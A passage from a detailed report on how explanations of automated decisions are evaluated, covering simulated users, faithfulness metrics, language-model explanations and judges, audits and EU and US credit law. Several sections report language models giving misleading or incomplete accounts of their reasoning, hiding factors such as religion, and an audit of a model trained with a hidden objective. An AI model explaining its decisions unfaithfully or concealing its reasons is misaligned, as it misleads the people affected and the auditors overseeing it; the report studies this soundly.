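| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
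| | Model's prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulated users picked out the methods that helped people most, but they were far more accurate than people, so their scores do not predict how well people will do. Small differences between methods may also not hold for people. When predicting the effect of a change, simulated users did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, but people did slightly worse.

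SHAP was among the best methods for finding the data error but was of no use for predicting the effect of a change. This is unsurprising, because Shapley values do not forecast what a change would do. A single quality score for SHAP could not have predicted both results.

Martin and colleagues applied the idea to the second fraud experiment. They trained simulated users on 1,000 purchases and tested them on the 500 that the analysts had seen with each method. Regret was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with only the data and score. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the simulation, like the experiment, showed no clear benefit from explanations.

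Agreement between two null results is weak evidence, because small samples and wide intervals would tend to produce a null result in both. The simulated users also decided differently from the analysts. Their outputs predicted which purchases an analyst would call fraudulent with an AUC between 0.68 and 0.73, no better than the fraud model's own score.

Simulation is still a reasonable way to decide what to test on people. Martin and colleagues gave simulated users only the score and the explanation, without the transaction data. Regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter, from 7.1% to 7.2%, but rose with LIME from 10.3% to 15.2%. Analysts might therefore save time by reading only a TreeInterpreter explanation, though this would have to be tested with real analysts. The three methods ranked in the same order in this test as in the analysts' feature scores for fraudulent purchases, but two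 unrelated rankings of three methods would match one time in six.

### When scores and people agree

The simulations agreed with people because the simulated user was scored on the same task that people had to do, and each question had a right answer. Most metrics are not computed this way. A deletion score, for example, is the same whether someone wants to find a data error or predict the effect of a change.

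Studies of images have mostly found that general-purpose metrics predict people's performance poorly. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested saliency maps on people who classified photographs with an AI's help. The maps' automatic scores correlated poorly with the joint accuracy of person and AI. On the difficult task of distinguishing dog breeds, people with saliency maps did worse than the AI alone. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found a weak, possibly negative, relationship between attribution methods' deletion scores and their practical usefulness on three datasets. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and also concluded that automated metrics typically diverge from user-study results.

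Ratings sometimes match measured performance. In the first fraud experiment, analysts gave LIME low marks for speed, and they did take longer with it, averaging 50 seconds per decision compared with 46 for TreeSHAP and 43 for TreeInterpreter. They had just experienced that difference in speed, but they had much less chance to judge whether an explanation made them more accurate, because no one told them which decisions were right.

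*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that people who were more satisfied after a practice session made fewer errors (correlation −0.391). Ratings of the explanations' explanatory power had a similar correlation with errors (−0.321), but satisfaction with the AI agent had almost no correlation (−0.068). These correlations compare people rather than explanations, so they may only show that people who were doing well gave higher ratings. Participants were about as satisfied with the agent when it gave placebo explanations (a control) as when it gave explanations they could act on.

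A simplified task can also give a misleading result. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who found that neither people's success at forward simulation nor their own ratings predicted how much explanations helped them with a real decision. A simulated user trained on forward simulation could therefore choose the best method for that task and still be a poor guide to which method would help a fraud team.

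### Why weak correlations do not refute a faithfulness metric

Deletion and similar metrics can be working properly even when people dislike the explanations that score well. For example, a refusal letter that correctly names the age of the applicant's car as a reason for the decision should get a high faithfulness score, but a credit officer would probably rate it low. Across many such cases, scores and ratings would be negatively correlated.

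*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that people often confuse faithfulness with usefulness. A faithful explanation may not improve decisions even if people understand it perfectly. The software calculates it from the model and the case, so it contains no new facts about whether a purchase is fraudulent. It can help an analyst notice something in the data or see that the model has made a mistake. But if the analyst would have noticed anyway, the explanation only adds reading time. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiment, because the model had probably learned the same signals the analysts used.

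A weak correlation can also mean that one of the measurements is poor. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that metrics for saliency maps can be statistically unreliable, and that small differences in how researchers calculate them can significantly change the results. Measures of human performance can be poor too. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) points out that multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses, which can hide a real effect. Researchers who find no correlation usually cannot tell which of these explanations is correct.

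A better way to test a faithfulness metric is to use a model whose decision process is known, such as the loan formula, and check whether the metric scores the correct explanation higher than incorrect ones. A metric that passes may be suitable for finding faults in a model, but a bank would still need an experiment with its own staff to learn whether the explanations improve decisions.

The choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for. For example, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, point out that an engineer debugging a model needs a faithful explanation, while a lay user might accept a less faithful one that is shorter. They note that software can usually measure properties such as faithfulness and stability, but that researchers should ideally ask people whether an explanation is easy to understand or fits what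 they already know.

People often use their own opinion to check a metric. *ExCritique* (2026) describes interviews with nine practitioners and researchers, all of whom said that automated scores were becoming a popular way to judge explanations. One explained that "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it". This is a sensible way to check a clarity score. But using it to check a faithfulness score would favour metrics that reward plausible explanations, and would lead people to reject a metric when it correctly showed that a model had used unexpected reasons.

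## Written explanations from language models

A language model can explain a decision in a few sentences. These are easy to read but hard to test, because the deletion test needs an order in which to remove features and infidelity needs a number for each feature, and a paragraph may not supply either.

A credit officer would probably accept a refusal letter that mentions "limited repayment capacity and recent arrears", because the phrase resembles the notes in real credit files. Language models have learned from a lot of professional writing, so they can produce such a phrase whether or not arrears affected the decision.

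In some systems, a language model makes the decision and then explains it. In others, a separate model produces a score and the language model only describes it. Explanations are easier to check in the second kind of system, provided the language model is given accurate information to describe.

### Describing a credit model

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained two models on 39,239 loans from the US lender LendingClub to predict default from 24 features. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each of 500 loans, they ranked the features by their contribution to the prediction, using Shapley values for XGBoost.

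Geng and colleagues first gave three language models these rankings and asked for an exact copy. The 3,000 outputs contained one error, in which "Past 2 Years" became "Past 2 Months" in a feature name. The models only had to return a list, so the experiment does not show whether they would keep to the ranking or add claims when writing a paragraph. They were also not tested on shuffled rankings, which could show whether a model reports a surprising order or replaces it with a more sensible one.

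The researchers then withheld the rankings, gave the language models only the borrower's data and the predicted risk, and asked them to name the four most important features. Four features picked at random would include, on average, 4/24 (16.7%) of the correct ones.

| Credit model | Language model | Correct features, no examples | Correct features, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% |
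| | Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| | Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Without examples, three of the six results were worse than chance. Two worked examples helped, especially with the logistic regression. But if the same features matter for many borrowers, a language model could improve just by repeating the features listed in the examples.

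Newer language models might guess a credit model's reasons more accurately, but they would still be guessing, because a loan application doesn't contain the credit model's weights. Two banks could refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and a language model that saw only the application and the risk score could easily give the same explanation for both refusals. Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should restate attributions that other software has calculated. That seems right, as long as someone checks the text against the attributions.

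### Scoring text against experts' criteria

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a written explanation uses the reasons an expert would use. The benchmark, first released in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, covers seven tasks, such as predicting from hospital records whether a patient will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

Ten experts in medicine, astronomy and psychology decided on the criteria. For example, one criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 increases the risk. To save the experts' time, an OpenAI research tool drafted each list of criteria from published literature, and the experts then removed, added and revised items. This loses some of the benefit of asking experts beforehand, because they started from a model's suggestions.

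GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, does the scoring. It splits an explanation into separate claims and discards any that the input does not support or that do not help explain the prediction. It then groups the remaining claims by criterion, because some criteria need several claims together. For example, one sepsis rule requires at least two abnormal signs. Each group scores 1 if it fully meets its criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. The final score is

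$$\text{T-FIX score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k:\,c_i\in G_k} s_k$$

where $n$ is the number of claims, $c_i$ is the $i$-th claim, $G_k$ is the group for criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is that group's score. A claim in several groups takes the highest of their scores, and a claim in none gets 0.

Suppose an explanation makes five claims: the patient is 72, has a high temperature, is breathing fast, looks unwell, and will probably develop sepsis. The first meets the age criterion, and the next two together meet the rule about abnormal signs. The fourth meets no criterion, and the fifth only repeats the prediction. The score is 3/5 = 0.6. An explanation that mentioned only the patient's age would score 1, so the formula penalises irrelevant claims but not omissions.

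The experts checked the scoring less thoroughly than they worked on the criteria. They discussed 10 to 20 claims per task in interviews and, according to Havaldar and colleagues, largely agreed with the scores. In astronomy, however, GPT-5-mini gave full marks to the claim that fading at all wavelengths pointed to one type of supernova, and the experts objected that many short-lived events fade in this way. A surgeon who reviewed the gallbladder task found claims about tissue that was not in the picture.

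The accuracy figures come from six of the paper's authors, who are PhD students in machine learning. They checked 35 explanations and rated the final scoring step 92.3% accurate, counting borderline labels as half right. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.41.

Havaldar and colleagues scored explanations from six language models. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores when they prompted the models only for an answer and an explanation.

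| Task | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmology from maps of matter | 0.742 | 0.901 |
| Type of supernova or other object | 0.630 | 0.891 |
| Politeness | 0.827 | 0.891 |
| Emotion | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Safe areas in gallbladder surgery | 0.538 | 0.757 |
| Risk of cardiac arrest | 0.315 | 0.675 |
| Risk of sepsis | 0.355 | 0.562 |

The medical scores are the lowest, but the rows are not strictly comparable because each task has its own criteria. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question their own reasoning generally did not help.

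T-FIX measures expert agreement, which Havaldar and colleagues distinguish from faithfulness, but they blur the two when interpreting their results. Scores had little or no correlation with the accuracy of the models' answers, and they take this to suggest that leading models "do not appear to rely on expert reasoning". But the scores measure only what the models wrote. A model could use a patient's age and temperature but explain its answer badly, or write a textbook explanation for an answer it reached some other way.

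### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. Suppose a language model rejects a loan application from someone with heavy debt and missed payments, and its explanation is that the debt was decisive. An observer who believes this will expect the model to approve the same applicant without the debt. If the model still rejects the application, the explanation was misleading.

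*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this kind of test counterfactual simulation, and applies it to feature attributions put into words as well as to models' own explanations. In February 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used it on 18 language models. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the new answer with and without the explanation. The measure is normalised simulatability gain:

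$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the observer's accuracy with and without explanations. If an observer predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them, the gain is 9 out of a possible 30, so NSG is 30%. A negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For most subjects, they took both questions from real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the unrealistic inputs that distort deletion tests. The observers were five language models, some of which were also among the 18 tested.

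Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Average NSG varied widely by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For one model with an NSG of 35.6%, even a perfect observer could have reached only 77.8%.

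Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading: all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Someone who had read the stated principle would have expected it to continue again.

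Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This lowered NSG by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes. Since a substitute cannot be a report of what went on inside the model that answered, it probably helps because the two models reason about heart disease in similar ways. Much of the gain may therefore come from sensible explanations of the task rather than from accurate self-reports.

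The observers in this study were all software. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had people make predictions too, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

Explanations may be less useful when a model behaves strangely. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

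Karvonen and colleagues had an observer model predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Three tools that read the other model's internal activity did not improve the observer's predictions. One of them, a natural language autoencoder, describes that activity in English. Its descriptions nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but for edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% stated that this part of the prompt caused it. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour, with mixed results. These findings do not contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, who tested models' own explanations of routine classifications.

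The autoencoder's training may help explain the result. A description earns a reward if a second network can use it to rebuild the original internal activity. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this tests whether the text contains enough information to identify the activity, not whether the text describes it truthfully. Similarly, an account number identifies a bank customer without describing them.

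### Reasons that models leave out

A prediction test can reveal a missing reason only if the changed question alters that reason. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for missing reasons directly, testing seven language models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. One model read a few applications and suggested factors that might matter, such as gender or writing style. Software then wrote two versions of each application, with and without a suggested factor, and compared the decisions.

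Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor as an unstated bias if it shifted decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain, and if it appeared as a reason in no more than 30% of the models' written reasoning for pairs with different decisions.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed in a single sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable. It approved the other, judging that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A credit officer who saw either explanation alone would have little reason to object.

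Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision changed. Some of those changes may have been random, in which case leaving out religion would be correct. The evidence that religion mattered is the imbalance across all the applications, which no single explanation could have revealed.

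Models often state such factors. Six of the seven cited Spanish language ability in hiring decisions. The seventh, QwQ-32B, favoured candidates who had it by 4 percentage points but did not usually give this as a reason.

### Language models as judges of explanations

Researchers increasingly ask language models to rate explanations, as T-FIX does. Small studies suggest that this works for some questions but not others. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared a model judge with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The model and the people mostly agreed on whether an explanation gave the cause and suggested a useful action, but agreed less on whether it was brief enough.

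*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several model judges with one legal expert on 30 documents from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement was fair at best (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4) and too uncertain to rely on.

A model judge's scores can also be better than its written justifications. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), experts reviewed a model judge's assessments of answers about shipping rules. The experts agreed well on whether its scores were valid (kappa 0.79), but hardly at all on the quality of its justifications (kappa 0.12).

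Model judges also affect what researchers conclude about plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) found a positive correlation between the two. The paper measured faithfulness by changing words in a question, then restoring parts of the model's original internal activity to see which parts affected its answer. It did the same for the model's explanation and counted the explanation as more faithful if the two patterns of effects were similar. Similar patterns suggest that the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the question, although the explanation could still describe those parts wrongly.

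GPT-4o rated the plausibility of each explanation using six questions, with reference explanations written by people as a guide. One question was whether the explanation accurately reflected the AI's decision-making, which GPT-4o had no way to determine. No human experts rated the explanations.

The correlation is based on only six models and two datasets, with 100 examples for each task, and Yeo and colleagues urge caution because of the small sample. All six models were versions of Google's Gemma 2, and the larger ones and those trained to follow instructions tended to do better on both measures, so general ability could have produced the correlation. The correlation does not show that the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is likely to be the more faithful one.

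### What users found wrong with automated scores

*ExCritique* describes a tool for inspecting automated scores, which 16 AI researchers and practitioners tried out. They examined a model's answers to questions about pictures, along with its written explanations and three scores. Each score relies on other models:

- Visual Fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims that a model confirms from the picture.
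- Concept Attribution is the share of relevant things in the picture, as listed by a model, that the explanation mentions.
- Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives, after software has hidden the answer words.

Participants complained that the lists of relevant things included irrelevant items and presented every item as equally important. They also found some of the questions used to check claims against the picture uninformative.

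For a picture of a cow and a sheep, the model wrongly answered that their relationship was symbiotic rather than competitive. Its explanation scored a perfect 1.0 for Concept Attribution because it mentioned both animals. It scored only 0.333 for Visual Fidelity, partly because general knowledge about how animals share grazing can't be confirmed from a picture. For Contrastiveness, a model rated the text's support for competition at 0.995 and for symbiosis at 0.915. The resulting score of 0.915 / (0.995 + 0.915) = 0.479 correctly reflected that the explanation supported both answers.

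In another example, the model described a black shirt as white, and the explanation scored 0.001 for Contrastiveness. The low score looks right, but a correct explanation might have scored just as low, because hiding the colour words had removed most of the evidence the score depends on.

With *ExCritique*, participants flagged an average of 2.44 doubtful explanations or scores in ten minutes, compared with 1.69 using a spreadsheet. No one independently checked whether these flags were correct. Most participants were PhD students, so the study shows what technically trained users notice rather than what subject experts would say.

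### Why agreement with a model judge is not expert validation

Developers might defend a metric by showing that it agrees with a model judge, and defend the judge by citing a study in which it agreed with people. Two fairly strong correlations do not guarantee a third. If the metric and the judge have a correlation of 0.7, and so do the judge and the experts, the correlation between the metric and the experts could be as low as

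$$0.7\times0.7-\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.7^2)}=-0.02$$

or practically zero. The actual figure may well be higher, but only experts' ratings can show that. An earlier study of the judge may also have used a different task, and a judge that matches people on common-sense questions may not match credit officers on refusal letters.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence still, because they learn from similar text and may share the same mistakes. Havaldar and colleagues repeated their scoring on three tasks with two other judges and got similar rankings, so their results do not depend much on the choice of judge. But all three judges could score fluent medical language too highly. A bank that wanted a model to score its refusal letters would need its own credit officers to rate a sample of the same letters without seeing the model's scores. Even a perfect match would show only that the model could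 predict which letters the officers find convincing.

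## What makes an automated decision auditable

An automated decision is auditable to the extent that someone other than the developer can use records and repeatable tests to check claims about how the software reached it. The reviewer might be a regulator, a court-appointed expert or a refused applicant's lawyer. They must be able to identify the model and data behind the decision, reproduce the decision and its explanation, and test and contest the stated reasons. A credit officer's approval of the refusal letter does very little to help the reviewer identify the model and data or reproduce the decision, but it helps more with testing and contesting the reasons.

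### From the record to the complaint

Banks update their models, so a reviewer needs to know which version made the decision. Suppose the bank refused our applicant in March using the formula 0.5 × debt + 0.3 × missed payments + 0.2 × short employment, then swapped the first two weights in May. In June, a reviewer who runs the new version on the old application gets the same score of 1.0 and the same refusal. But the main reason is now missed payments instead of debt, so the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the March letter was false. To prevent this, the bank has to store the model version, the exact inputs, the cut-off and the reference applicant it used for the explanation. A credit officer might notice an implausible input, such as a monthly income entered as an annual one, but cannot tell from the letter which model version made the decision.

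To reproduce the decision, the reviewer runs the stored model again and compares the results. The score should match, but the explanation may differ slightly. 24 features have about 6 × 10²³ possible orders, so software often estimates Shapley values from a random sample of them. The bank should therefore record the random seed so that the reviewer can draw the same sample. An officer's approval doesn't show that the letter can be regenerated.

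The dispute over the €10 phone contract in Austria shows what happens without such records. According to the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit agency told the customer that it had given certain data about her equal weighting. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, but the phone company had refused her for poor credit. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose at a minimum:

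- the personal data it had used
- the formula behind the score
- the value it gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

With these, she could recalculate her score. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the information was accurate.

To test the reasons for a decision, a reviewer needs to run the model on altered inputs, such as the same application without the debt, so stored results are not enough. Experts can suggest what to test, as radiologists did when they noticed a model highlighting chest tubes. But they tend to accept familiar reasons, so the reviewer should also test features that no one suspects. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, warn that a lender can deliberately or accidentally produce explanations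 that hide the role of a feature such as gender. The reviewer should therefore generate explanations independently instead of relying on the lender's.

An applicant may contest a decision because the facts are wrong. If she had already repaid a debt, the bank can correct the record and run the model again, and her score of 0.5 falls below the cut-off of 0.6. Or she may accept the facts but object to the reason. For example, she may have been in her job for only a short time because she left the last one to care for a parent. Expert judgement matters most in this second case, since no metric can determine whether a lender should count that against her. The expert also needs the authority to change the decision.

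People harmed by an automated decision usually play no part in audits, because they don't know that it harmed them or cannot afford to challenge it. Stumpf, Teso and Daly make this point in *Explainability in Focus*, which reports on a 2025 seminar about how to evaluate explanations, held at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

Auditors also learn little about a model as a whole from a complete record of one decision. For example, one language model favoured loan applicants from minority religions, but the pattern became visible only across 2,500 applications. Stumpf and colleagues therefore consider explanations of a model's overall behaviour the most useful kind for audits, although a single odd explanation can show auditors where to look.

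### Testing reviewers with planted faults

Even with full records, reviewers may fail to recognise a bad model. Researchers can measure this by training some models with a known defect. For example, a credit model might rely on application numbers because the bank happened to enter most of the defaults in one batch. The researchers train other models without the defect, then show reviewers explanations from both kinds without saying which is which.

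Suppose a reviewer examines ten faulty models and ten sound ones:

| | Flagged as faulty | Passed as sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound models | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The reviewer flagged six of the ten faulty models and four of the ten sound ones, which is weak evidence of any skill. Someone who flagged ten of the twenty models at random would catch at least six of the faulty ones about a third of the time.

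Even if these rates were exact, they would be of limited use where faults are rare. If 5% of the models banks use have this defect, the probability that a flagged model is faulty is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.6}{0.05\times0.6+0.95\times0.4}\approx0.07$$

About 93% of the reviewer's warnings would be false alarms. A pass would be hardly more informative, because it would lower the probability of a fault only from 5% to 3.4%.

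The test also needs a comparison group that sees the models' predictions but no explanations. If that group does equally well, the explanations did not help. The results may still be too optimistic, because researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, and reviewers who know that some models are faulty will probably look harder than they would at work.

In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a fault that the user does not know to look for. They added artificial signals to training images, such as a small tag or a blurred background, so that models learned to rely on them. Feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation were all ineffective when the user did not know what the signal was, especially if it was hard to see, like the blur. Feature attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a signal when it did not. A feature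 attribution can therefore help to confirm a suspicion, but one that looks normal is poor evidence that a model has no such fault.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a related exercise with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, while the others could also examine its internals and training data. This limited access is a likely reason the fourth team failed, though four teams are too few to confirm it. All the teams investigated the same faulty model, so the exercise did not measure how often they would wrongly flag a sound one.

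### What the law requires

A legal duty to explain can require reasons to be understandable, accurate, or both. Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the Austrian case that this explanation must both describe the actual procedure accurately and be intelligible. A detailed description of every step is not concise enough, but the company must still explain the system, however complex it is.

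The Vienna court had also asked whether the customer must receive enough information to check the explanation's accuracy herself. The Court of Justice did not clearly give her that right. If a company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see. Under the ruling, Austria also cannot exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

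Article 15(1)(h) mainly covers decisions made without human involvement, but a lender cannot always avoid it by having an employee confirm the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

National courts can be more specific. Bauer and colleagues describe a 2025 order in which the regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, required a credit agency to disclose how it had weighted each item of data and what the score would have been without that item. Our applicant's score would be 0.5 without the debt, 0.7 without the missed payments and 0.8 without the short employment. Anyone with access to the model can check these figures, but like the deletion test, they can mislead when two features interact or carry the same information.

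When a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness by automated means, Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive also entitles the consumer to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" from a person, including the logic and risks involved. Member states have had to apply the directive since 20 November 2026.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Both articles are therefore meant to inform the bank and its staff rather than the applicant.

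Article 86 entitles people affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in it and of its main elements (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*). It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so the GDPR will often take precedence.

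*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 of the Act. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as much of the software that reads X-rays. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

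Article 86 may not yet help people when a bank refuses them credit. If a high-risk system is already in use before the rules on such systems take effect, the amended Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. For credit scoring, the date is 2 December 2027, so on a literal reading the article does not yet cover any credit model now in use. A court might interpret it differently.

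Article 86 also leaves out two of our earlier examples. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which generally don't include diagnostic software regulated as a medical device. Annex III's entry on credit scoring exempts software that detects financial fraud.

US law requires lenders that refuse credit to give specific reasons, including the principal ones, that accurately describe the factors they considered or scored. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. These duties apply whether a person or a model made the decision. An accurate reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, can still be puzzling. Lenders must also keep the application, the information they used to assess it and the statement of reasons for 25 months. These records help a reviewer identify the data behind a decision, but not necessarily the version of the model.

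| Rule | When it applies to credit scoring | Must reasons be understandable? | Must they be accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Now | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Now | Yes | Not stated |
| AI Act, Article 13 | From 2 December 2027 | Yes, to the lender | Yes, for the instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 | Yes, to the person overseeing the system | Only indirectly |
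| AI Act, Article 86 | Since 2 August 2026, but perhaps not to existing models | Yes | Not stated |
| US rules on refusing credit | Now | Partly | Yes |

Even where the table entry is "not stated", a court would probably reject a false explanation, since it could hardly be "meaningful" or explain the assessment. None of these rules specifies a faithfulness metric or a minimum score, so a lender has to choose its own test and be ready to defend it.

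The right to an explanation is also difficult to enforce. Bauer and colleagues argue that courts and data protection authorities often lack the technical knowledge to judge whether an explanation is adequate. In Germany, people can enforce this right only in the civil courts, where a company cannot show its model to the judge without also showing it to the opposing party.

Bauer and colleagues propose an intermediary that would hold lenders' models and training data securely and write explanations for applicants and regulators. It could run independent tests without publishing trade secrets. But a public agency might be slow and short of expertise, while a private company paid by the lenders would have a conflict of interest. Storing so much personal data in one place would also create security risks. The lender would still have to provide its own explanation, and any discrepancy between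 the two explanations could expose it to legal claims. That may discourage lenders from taking part, although applicants would benefit from seeing such discrepancies.

### Combining the evidence for one credit model

Stumpf and colleagues list different criteria for different uses of explanations:

| Purpose | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Auditing a system | Whether the auditor actually understands it, and whether explanations are faithful, stable and cover enough cases; the auditor's stated trust |
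| Improving a model | How much better the model becomes when people correct it with explanations than without them |
| Supporting a decision, such as which patient gets an intensive care bed | Whether staff choose the right patient, and whether they follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong |

They consider the joint performance of people and AI irrelevant to an audit, along with people's reliance on AI. That seems right, because an explanation can accurately reveal discrimination without helping a loan officer predict who will repay. They do consider the auditor's trust relevant, which is less convincing, because an auditor who proves that a model is unfair has done a good job without trusting it.

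Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking whether an explanation is technically correct before testing it on users. A bank can follow this order by matching each claim it wants to make to a test that could prove it wrong:

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The letters list the features that mattered most to the score | Replace each feature with its reference value and run the model again | A feature missing from the letter lowers the score more than a listed one |
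| Credit officers accept these reasons | Officers rate randomly chosen letters, with control letters mixed in | They reject many genuine letters, or approve the controls just as often |
| Officers decide better with explanations | Assign applications at random to review with or without explanations, then compare repayment | Losses are no lower with explanations |

Suppose the bank refused 5,000 applicants last year. For the faithfulness test, it draws 300 of their letters at random and finds that 15 (5%) omit a feature that mattered more than a listed one. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 8%, so probably 150 to 400 of the year's letters have this fault. The bank should look for what the 15 have in common, such as features that interact, then correct the software and test a new random sample.

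The credit officers rate the letters after the bank has corrected the software, because otherwise some of their answers would concern reasons the model had not used. They receive 100 letters chosen at random from those that passed the new test, mixed with 20 control letters that give another applicant's reasons. If they approve 80 of the genuine letters and 5 of the controls, they evidently pay attention to whether the reasons fit the applicant.

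The 20 genuine letters the officers rejected may be the most useful result. Suppose 12 of them list a short time at the current address. These letters passed the faithfulness test, so the model does use that feature. The bank should check whether the feature predicts default in new data, and whether it disadvantages a legally protected group, such as recent immigrants. If it doesn't predict default, the model needs to change. If it does, the officers may have been wrong about its value, but using it could still be unfair.

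Testing whether explanations improve decisions is much harder. Suppose officers make the wrong decision on 20% of borderline applications, and the bank hopes that explanations will reduce this to 17%. It would need about 2,600 reviews with explanations and as many without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If some officers are consistently better than others, it may need more.

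The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, a problem that Stumpf and colleagues also mention. It could test officers on old loans with known outcomes, but these include only people it once approved. Or it could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some losses in return for better evidence.

The bank has to correct any unfaithful letters even if explanations improve decisions. Faithful explanations may be worth keeping for applicants and auditors even if they do not improve decisions.

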